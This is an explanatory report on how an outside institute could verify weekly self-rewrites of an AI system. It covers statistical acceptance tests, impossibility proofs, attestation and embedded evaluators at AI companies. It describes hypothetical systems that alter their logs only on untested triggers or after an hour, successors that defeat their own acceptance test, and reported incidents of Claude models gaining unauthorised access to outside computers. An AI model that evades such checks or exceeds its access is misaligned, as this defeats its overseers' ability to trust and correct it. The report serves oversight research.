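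They also ran the scheme on an image classifier as it was actually trained. The first successor was right on 3,941 sampled images that its predecessor got wrong, and wrong on 954 that its predecessor got right, so the test accepted it. For the second successor, these counts were 401 and 405, and the test rejected it. Two decisions are too few to establish a long-run error rate. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count their earlier training results as certified improvements, because the evidence they had kept did not support the certificates.

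In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) adapted the scheme to agents that repair software. The language model stays frozen while the agent edits its own instructions and working limits. Each decision produces a certificate recording how much of the error budget it used, which an outside verifier could inspect afterwards. The method also subtracts an allowance for how an edit changes the data used to judge it. Each statistical component has a published proof, but Sengupta leaves open whether the combination is safe when the tested system produces its own proposals and data.

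On 52 programming tasks, Sengupta's full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in a single run each. Sengupta left the gate for self-edits out of these runs to save time, so the gains are not evidence about the gate.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. Their test guarantees a minimum gain from each accepted change, and they prove that, with high probability, these gains add up over the whole run. A change passes only if its gain on tasks the agent currently fails exceeds the sum of the measurement error and the largest permitted loss on tasks the agent currently does well. An agent that rarely fails has little left to gain, so eventually no change can pass. If each task scores 0 or 1, a change to an agent that fails 1 task in 1,000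 can pass only if the permitted loss and the measurement error total less than about 0.1%. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit with a second test that estimates each candidate's actual losses, but smaller gains still take more test tasks to confirm.

### Small declines that add up

Quality can also fall even when every decision follows the rules. A new drug can sometimes be approved if trials show only that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each drug is compared only with the last one approved, the standard can drop a little with each approval, which statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied how this could happen with medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

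The simulated software had to detect an illness. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detected) nor specificity (the share of healthy people it cleared) fell by more than 5 percentage points, and at least one of them rose. The simulated manufacturer released an update that lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, then an update that did the reverse. Each update was acceptable, but each such pair lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

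One approval policy compared each update only with the latest approved version. Over 200 rounds, it approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%.

Comparing every update with the original version prevents a slide below the starting point, but it does not protect later improvements. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then got alternately worse and better. Both figures ended at 74.9% when updates were compared only with the original, and at 79.9% when an update had to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it, under an error budget. The stricter rule, with its error budget, kept both figures at about 78% in the first simulation.

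Feng and colleagues returned each share to the budget after a set period, because a permanent budget leads to what statisticians call alpha-death, in which the shares become so small that the test approves almost nothing. Their approach limits the errors within any such period but not over the software's whole life. They suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

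The institute applies the same limit of 1 in 1,000 to version 100 as to version 1, so the measured rate can't rise gradually in this way. A rule that allowed each version to be 0.01 percentage points worse than the last would permit a rise of 0.52 points in a year, about five times the limit. But a fixed limit constrains only the behaviour it covers, so the system could become steadily worse at its clerical work while leaving its log alone.

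*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that online tests of this kind control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues simulated shifts that sometimes made inferior versions look better. Their budgeted policy finished with a sensitivity and specificity of 63%, while the original software, left unchanged, would have scored 77% at that point. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was about 2 points.

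### A proof that tests must eventually fail

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that no test of the usual kind can keep a self-improving system both safe and improving for ever. Let δ*ₙ* be the chance that test *n* accepts an unsafe successor, and *Tₙ* the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is infinite.

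If the sum of δ*ₙ* is finite, the expected number of false acceptances is limited, even over an endless run. If the sum of *Tₙ* is infinite, a steady supply of safe successors would lead to unlimited acceptances. The condition on *Tₙ* rules out a test that rejects everything, and the condition on δ*ₙ* rules out one that accepts everything.

The proof assumes that safe and unsafe successors can give the same test results, though with different probabilities. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability of result *x* for a safe successor divided by its probability for an unsafe one. If the test accepts every result in a set *A*, then

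*T* = ∫*_A* *r* d*P*⁻,

where *P*⁻ is the distribution of results for unsafe successors. Hölder's inequality limits the integral of a product by treating its factors separately. For any number *a* greater than 1, it gives

*T* ≤ (∫ *r^a* d*P*⁻)^(1/*a*) × δ^(1 − 1/*a*).

The first factor measures how different safe and unsafe successors appear in the test. Suppose it has the same value, *C*, for every version. Making the test stricter lowers δ, which also forces *T* down. If δ*ₙ* shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*² and *a* = 3, then *Tₙ* is at most a constant divided by *n*^(4/3). These bounds have a finite sum, so the expected number of accepted improvements is finite however long the system runs.

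Scrivens acknowledges that the inequality for a single test is standard and that the new step is applying it to an endless sequence. The theorem covers error shares that shrink at least as fast as 1/*n^p* for some *p* greater than 1. Shares that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), can fall outside it.

Another of Scrivens's theorems covers any way of dividing the budget over a finite run. Suppose test results follow bell curves whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart for safe and unsafe successors. With *N* proposals and a total false-acceptance risk of *B*, the sum of *Tₙ* can be at most

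*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a million proposals, with *B* = 1 and Δ = 1, the limit is about 87. Scrivens contrasts this with about 500,000 for a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts an unsafe successor. The larger figure assumes that the verifier accepts half of the safe ones.

### The sound verifier and the GPT-2 experiment

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version already shown to be safe by a margin *m*. If moving the weights by a distance *d* changes the relevant behaviour by at most *L* × *d*, then every version within *m*/*L* of the original is safe, and the verifier accepts exactly those versions.

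This is still a yes-or-no test, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because reading the weights gives it better information. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe successors can look alike, and that assumption fails in the region this test accepts, which contains no unsafe versions.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2 with a small adapter of 147,456 trainable weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the accepted region were safe, and the verifier accepted an estimated 35% of safe changes. But 92 of the 100 changes tested outside the region were also safe. The guarantee also depends on *L*, which Scrivens estimated by trying 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. To prove the guarantee without this estimate, Scrivens had to use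 at most 17,408 weights.

The tiny change in perplexity inside the region suggests that the bound is loose, though Scrivens takes it as a sign that the bound is tight. Under the estimated *L*, perplexity could have risen by about 0.43, but the largest observed rise was about 0.05. The experiment shows that small random changes rarely ruin GPT-2's predictions, but it doesn't show that training won't teach an agent to alter its log.

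This verifier needs the weights, so the institute couldn't run it from outside. The developer would have to supply a zero-knowledge proof or run the check in an enclave. Proving that two sets of weights are close is fairly simple, since the distance is a sum of squares. The developer would also have to prove the values of *m* and *L* for the rule about the log, but Scrivens offers no way to do this.

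Half a million accepted changes could still leave the system almost as it was, because every accepted version must stay within the same small distance of the original. To move further, the developer would have to establish a safety margin around a new starting point.

### Tests that grow with the version number

The limit of 87 assumes that every successor gets a test of the same strength, but the institute can strengthen a test by running more tasks. If each successor gets *k* independent measurements, the separation between safe and unsafe ones grows from Δ to Δ√*k*. In Scrivens's example, 23 measurements per successor would raise the limit from 87 to about 517,000. Scrivens's experiments on three physical systems found smaller separations, of 0.06 to 0.09. At those values, accepting half of the safe successors would take about 2,700 to 6,500 measurements per successor. These must be new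 observations of behaviour, because rereading the same property of the same weights would add no information.

Scrivens extends the theorem to successors whose test results change over time, but still requires a fixed upper limit on how different safe and unsafe successors look. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result and state this condition explicitly. If the evidence from each attempt is bounded in a certain sense and the error shares have a finite sum, the expected number of acceptances is finite. With 512 comparisons per attempt, their upper limit on that number is 2^512 times the error budget, which is too large to matter in practice. They note that increasing the evidence per attempt can remove the limit.

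None of these papers makes the following calculation, which applies the earlier formula for clean tasks to a shrinking error budget. The institute divides a 5% budget so that version *n* gets

α*ₙ* = 0.05 × 6/(π²*n*²).

These shares add up to exactly 5%. The test accepts version *n* only if it completes *mₙ* tasks without a violation, where

0.999^*mₙ* ≤ α*ₙ*, which gives *mₙ* ≈ 1,000 × (3.5 + 2 ln *n*).

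| Version | Share of the risk | Clean tasks needed | Chance of passing with 1 violation in 100,000 tasks | Chance of passing with 1 violation in 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 3,500 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 8,100 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 12,700 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10^−12 % | 31,100 | 0.73 | 0.002 |

The number of tasks grows slowly because each extra clean task multiplies an unacceptable version's chance of passing by at most 0.999. If each successor breaks the rule once in 100,000 tasks, the *n*th successor's chance of passing is roughly 0.97/*n*^0.02. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so both of Scrivens's conditions hold. The test would accept about 750,000 of the first million such successors on average. The conditions also hold for any line of successors that break the rule at no more than half the permitted rate.

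As the last column shows, a successor that breaks the rule once in 5,000 tasks, a fifth of the allowed rate, would almost certainly fail the test if it were version 100. The institute could accept more such versions by allowing a few violations in each test, but each test would then need even more tasks.

The amount of testing is manageable on a weekly schedule. Version 52 would need about 11,400 tasks, or 16 hours on the single GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison. A full year would take about 494,000 tasks, compared with 156,000 if the institute ignored the accumulation of errors. If it wanted a guarantee for one year only, it could divide the allowed probability of error equally among the 52 versions, and each would need about 6,900 clean tasks, or 361,000 for the year.

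The guarantee assumes that violations are as common in the test as in real use, so it doesn't cover a trigger that the test tasks never contain. Lu describes how to account for a known difference between testing and use by subtracting an allowance from the measured result. If the institute thought the violation rate might be 0.05 percentage points higher in real use than in the test, it would have to test against a limit of 0.05% instead of 0.1%, which would double the number of tasks.

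As with the proofs of test scores, the institute also needs fresh questions after each commitment. Even if no question leaks, each "pass" or "fail" reveals a little about the hidden questions, and these clues can add up over repeated attempts. Lu warns that using new random numbers in the grading doesn't fix overfitting to a reused benchmark. The institute therefore needs either to replace its secret tasks regularly or to argue separately that earlier results haven't influenced the new version.

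### Successors that react to the verdict

A test can also fail because a successor's behaviour depends on the test's own decision. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, because of this, no test program that always finishes can be both sound (accepting only real improvements) and complete (accepting every real improvement) for every possible successor.

The proof constructs a successor that defeats the test. Suppose the current program prints 0, and a program that prints 1 counts as an improvement. The new program runs the acceptance test on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

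- If the test accepts it, it prints 0, so the test has accepted something that is no improvement.
- If the test rejects it, it prints 1, so the test has rejected a real improvement.

A program can examine itself in this way because, by Kleene's recursion theorem, programs can be written to use their own complete description.

Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for all programs, whether what they compute has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about acceptance tests is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add an explicit example of a successor that fools a given test, and they extend the result to searching. Even a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and may read the code that generates the list, must sometimes fail.

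Randomness doesn't help either. If a test used random coin tosses and was wrong at most a third of the time on every input, another program could work through all the possible tosses and return the more likely verdict. That program would be the perfect test that the theorem rules out. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to build a successor that defeats the test, but such a successor still exists.

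The growing test in the previous calculation doesn't contradict this. It isn't complete, since it rejects some acceptable successors by bad luck and most of those close to the limit. It also estimates a violation rate over tasks of limited length, rather than deciding what a program would do in every situation.

Limits of this kind make a reliable test possible. Moser and colleagues restrict the running time of each successor, the number of proposals, and the time allowed to generate each proposal. The test can then run everything and compare the results. The self-contradicting program no longer causes trouble, because the complete test takes longer than any one successor may run. A successor that started to run the test inside itself would run out of time and score nothing. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the test can calculate them beforehand.

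The guarantee then covers only what happens within those limits. Moser and colleagues show how this can mislead over several updates. In a version of their example with 20 tasks and a time limit, the original program solves all 20 correctly but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task to score, but makes it answer another incorrectly. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program solves correctly at any speed has fallen from 20 to 10. Quality declines as in bio-creep, even though the test makes no random errors and nobody is trying to cheat.

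They recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit. To do this, the institute would include some tasks that last for days. A system that alters its log only after the first hour would pass any number of one-hour tasks.

### A system that certifies its own successor

A self-improving system could try to certify its successors itself, using proof instead of testing. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after it finds a formal proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. As Moser and colleagues explain, such a machine never accepts a false improvement if its proof system is sound. But in their setting, any given proof system leaves infinitely many true improvements unproven, so the machine would miss them. Such proofs are also very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so Wu and colleagues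 replaced them with statistical tests.

Self-certification also faces the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose a system is evaluating a successor that will act only when it has proved that the action is safe. The system can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so to approve it, the system needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. It can't have this assurance if both use the same proof system. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The system could approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

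An outside verifier avoids this because it doesn't have to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The institute can keep the same proof checker for every version and examine each proof as it arrives, or it can ignore the successor's reasoning and count violations. Its methods don't have to weaken from one version to the next, but they are still subject to the limits proved by Rice and by Moser and colleagues, and the institute still needs reasons to trust its checker. If the weekly rewrites could also change the acceptance test, the system would be certifying its own successors again.

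## Is attestation enough without people inside the company?

The institute can keep its acceptance test fixed and get a signed result every week, but somebody still has to decide what to test. So far the institute has decided this from its own offices, using only the information the developer chose to share. Many people who work on AI oversight think outsiders also need to read a company's internal records, talk to its engineers and look for problems nobody has mentioned. Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit such outsiders in the second half of 2026, so there is now some evidence of what they find.

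### The case for deeper access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only query a model learns too little. With the weights and activations, an auditor can search for harmful inputs more efficiently and retrain the model to reveal abilities that queries alone might miss. They also wanted auditors to see material such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

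Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compared black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. They list a level of access called "de facto white-box", where evaluators can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. A sealed white-box probe would give the institute something close to this, so nobody would have to enter the building to examine weights and activations. An enclave is less useful for examining documents and data, because an outsider who has never seen a company's records doesn't know which ones to ask for. Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations on the company's premises, but in March 2025 they considered these unfeasible.

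In January 2026, AVERI, which later took part in the double-blind pilot with Google, published the fullest case for giving auditors access inside the company, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and records of how a company uses its computing power, and to interview its staff. They also warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. For the institute, a perfect record for the version customers use would be no evidence about a version that only the developer's staff use.

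The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public material, depends less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company. Auditors at level 3 would take still less on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

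The institute's weekly test resembles the higher levels of this scale in that the institute doesn't have to take the developer's word for which model ran or what it scored. But the test covers one property of one system, which is closer to level 1.

Brundage and colleagues also think audit results should expire, since a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails, rather than after a fixed period. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, review the company again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch continuously for configuration changes. Attestation suits automatic expiry well, because the institute's certificate could lapse as soon as the system's combined digest changed. But a finding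 can also lapse because customers start using the system differently, which no digest would reveal.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, nonprofit or independent testing groups that now place staff inside AI companies. These contributors stand to benefit from demand for such work, but they also know better than most people what an outside tester can't see.

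### An auditor in a box

A language model inside an enclave could do some of the reading. In 2026 researchers released a working prototype, which they call an auditor in a box. The two parties first agree on a plan that lists the inputs, every program and prompt to run, and what the box may release. Both sign the plan and send their encrypted private data to the enclave. An open-weight model then reads the data, and a final program can reduce the output to a single bit.

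The institute could use such a box to ask whether any training example from the past week had rewarded the system for finishing a task with an incomplete log. An ordinary program would struggle to recognise every such example, but a capable language model might manage it. The institute would learn only "yes" or "no".

The designers distinguish two kinds of evidence that an auditor wants. A positive commitment is evidence that an agreed check ran and gave a certain answer, while a negative commitment is evidence that the developer did not do the forbidden thing elsewhere. The box provides only a positive commitment, because the developer could use other training data on machines it hasn't declared.

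The designers rely on people for the negative commitment. An evaluator with access to the company's data and code decides which questions are worth asking, turns each into a sealed check and connects it to the company's systems. Each check might then release one bit a week. The evaluator returns occasionally to confirm that the checks are still connected and to look for new questions.

The designers reason that this gives the auditor both commitments because the evaluator had access to the whole system, but in their own example the evaluator sees only part of the company's code. A visit also provides no direct evidence about the weeks that follow it. If the evaluator came every 13 weeks and the developer disconnected a check at a random moment, an average of six or seven versions would go unexamined before anyone noticed. A developer that reconnected the check before each visit might never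 be caught.

A developer that hands over its own data can edit it first, and the box will then sign a result that is correct only for the edited files. One suggested remedy is to let the box query the data centre directly. The institute could also require the files to match digests that the developer registered when it trained on them, as in Cankaya's proposal.

The wording of the prompts is also a problem. "Did training encourage the system to hide its actions?" and "Did any example reward an altered log?" could produce different answers from the same files, and the institute can't try either prompt on the developer's data before signing. The developer, however, can run its own copy of the model, because the model is public, and adjust a file until it passes, for instance by hiding instructions to the model in the text. A secret model would be harder to practise against, but the developer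 would then have to trust a model that it can't inspect and that might leak information through its verdicts. Five models from different countries could vote, so that at least three would have to collude to produce a false verdict.

The model will also make mistakes, so the designers let a flagged developer submit more evidence, which the box judges using prompts that both sides have signed. Every appeal goes into a public record, so if a developer keeps rewording its evidence until something works, the earlier rejections are visible. Because false alarms can be corrected, the parties can use a model that flags more readily and misses less.

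### What the companies let evaluators see

Putting people inside the company has quickly gone from proposal to practice. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff.

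Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information, but it can't veto their publications (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

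OpenAI followed in November with four groups. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two have published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

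| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | An agreed set of models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

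According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee reveals in conversation unless Apollo establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", though it is only the company's statement about itself. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the fact, Apollo may report the refusal.

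Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Its full findings, including those on internal-only models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it breaks chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from other safety researchers. The published terms support this complaint, since Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

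### What outsiders have found

Anthropic's staff made one discovery while preparing transcripts for METR, before METR's staff had read them. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, the staff preparing the transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

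A signed score from those tests could have looked normal. An attested test program with no network connection would have prevented the incidents, but only if somebody had thought to insist on one. Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, and it did so because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

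Whether the factor exceeded 2 mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had used non-public material to review an earlier report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make.

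The longest investigation so far measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees of Anthropic and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the
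 true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Attested tests could have supplied part of this. METR's main measurement came from a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An outsider with signed scores for every version could do the same calculation, but couldn't tell from the scores why progress sped up. METR needed the interviews and internal data even to guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

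METR's October review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is weaker evidence for embedding because its writers weren't embedded. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. The company could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

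Some of the questions they considered have no score. Anthropic builds that section of its risk report on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and a secret test could provide evidence about this. The seventh is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. To judge that, somebody has to read the analysis and think of what it leaves out.

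### Cost, consent and redaction

Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks, so the institute would need about 28 people working full time on one developer to investigate every weekly version in that depth. By comparison, the 3,000-task test takes about four hours on one GPU. Even embedded staff can read only a tiny part of what a large company's models produce. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, which would take one person about 4,000 working years to read at a minute each. Anthropic used a simple scan to narrow them to 9.2 million and had Claude review those, so the thoroughness of the search depended on the same family of models it was investigating.

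Lighter arrangements can cover more companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The assessment covered one month.

Access also depends on the company's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. The claim about social closeness draws on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its regulator away. Dependence on consent is a serious weakness, but attestation has it too, because the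 developer has to submit each version for testing. In both cases an outsider would probably notice if the developer stopped cooperating, but only a law or contract could compel it to continue.

Payment creates another conflict of interest. METR took no money from Anthropic for its study of research speed, though it used free AI tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that will also embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture clearly doesn't meet the standard set by Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to be free of commercial influence.

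Readers also have to trust the investigator's judgement, because they often can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster, which is reasonable given the subject. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what it had to leave out, but readers can't check those conclusions the way anyone with the right public keys can check a signed score. METR could help a little by publishing a digest of its full report as a commitment, so that a court or regulator that later obtained a copy could confirm that nobody had changed it.

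It is hard to imagine rival states giving each other's investigators employee-like access. A government would probably regard foreign investigators as spies if they could read a laboratory's messages and code. The inspectors Scher and Thiergart describe would count chips and install cameras, which requires much less access but would reveal far less about how the models behave. Attestation doesn't require any foreigner to read anything, but the two governments would first have to agree on whose chips to trust.

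### Dividing the institute's questions

For a single company under one country's laws, the institute could use both attestation and people inside the company, because some questions must be answered for every version and others require someone who can follow up on an unexpected reply.

| Question | Weekly attested test | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Did this version complete the 3,000 tasks without altering its log? | Answers it | Adds little |
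| Do customers get the version that the institute tested? | Answers it if every reply comes with a signed report | Adds little |
| Did the developer follow the approved update procedure? | Answers it for recorded updates | Can look for updates that nobody recorded |
| Do the test tasks resemble customers' work? | Can't answer it | Can compare them with real tasks and ask support staff |
| Do employees use an untested version? | Can't answer it | Can ask engineers and read job records, but may miss a well-hidden one |
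| Does the system do harm that the rule about the log doesn't cover? | Can't answer it | Can read complaints and incident reports |
| Why did one version do worse than the last? | Shows only which version changed | Can examine that week's data and ask who changed what |

A sealed program could take over part of the investigator's work once somebody knows what to look for. For example, it could count violations in a random sample of customers' tasks, or check the company's job records for models with unregistered digests. The program would still depend on the developer connecting it to all the relevant records, so an investigator would have to check those connections occasionally.

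The investigator's findings can also improve the weekly test. Suppose a support engineer mentions that customers with very long logs have complained about missing entries, and the investigator traces the missing entries to a trigger that the test tasks never contained. The institute could then add tasks with long logs, and the enclave would test every later version for the same fault without another visit.
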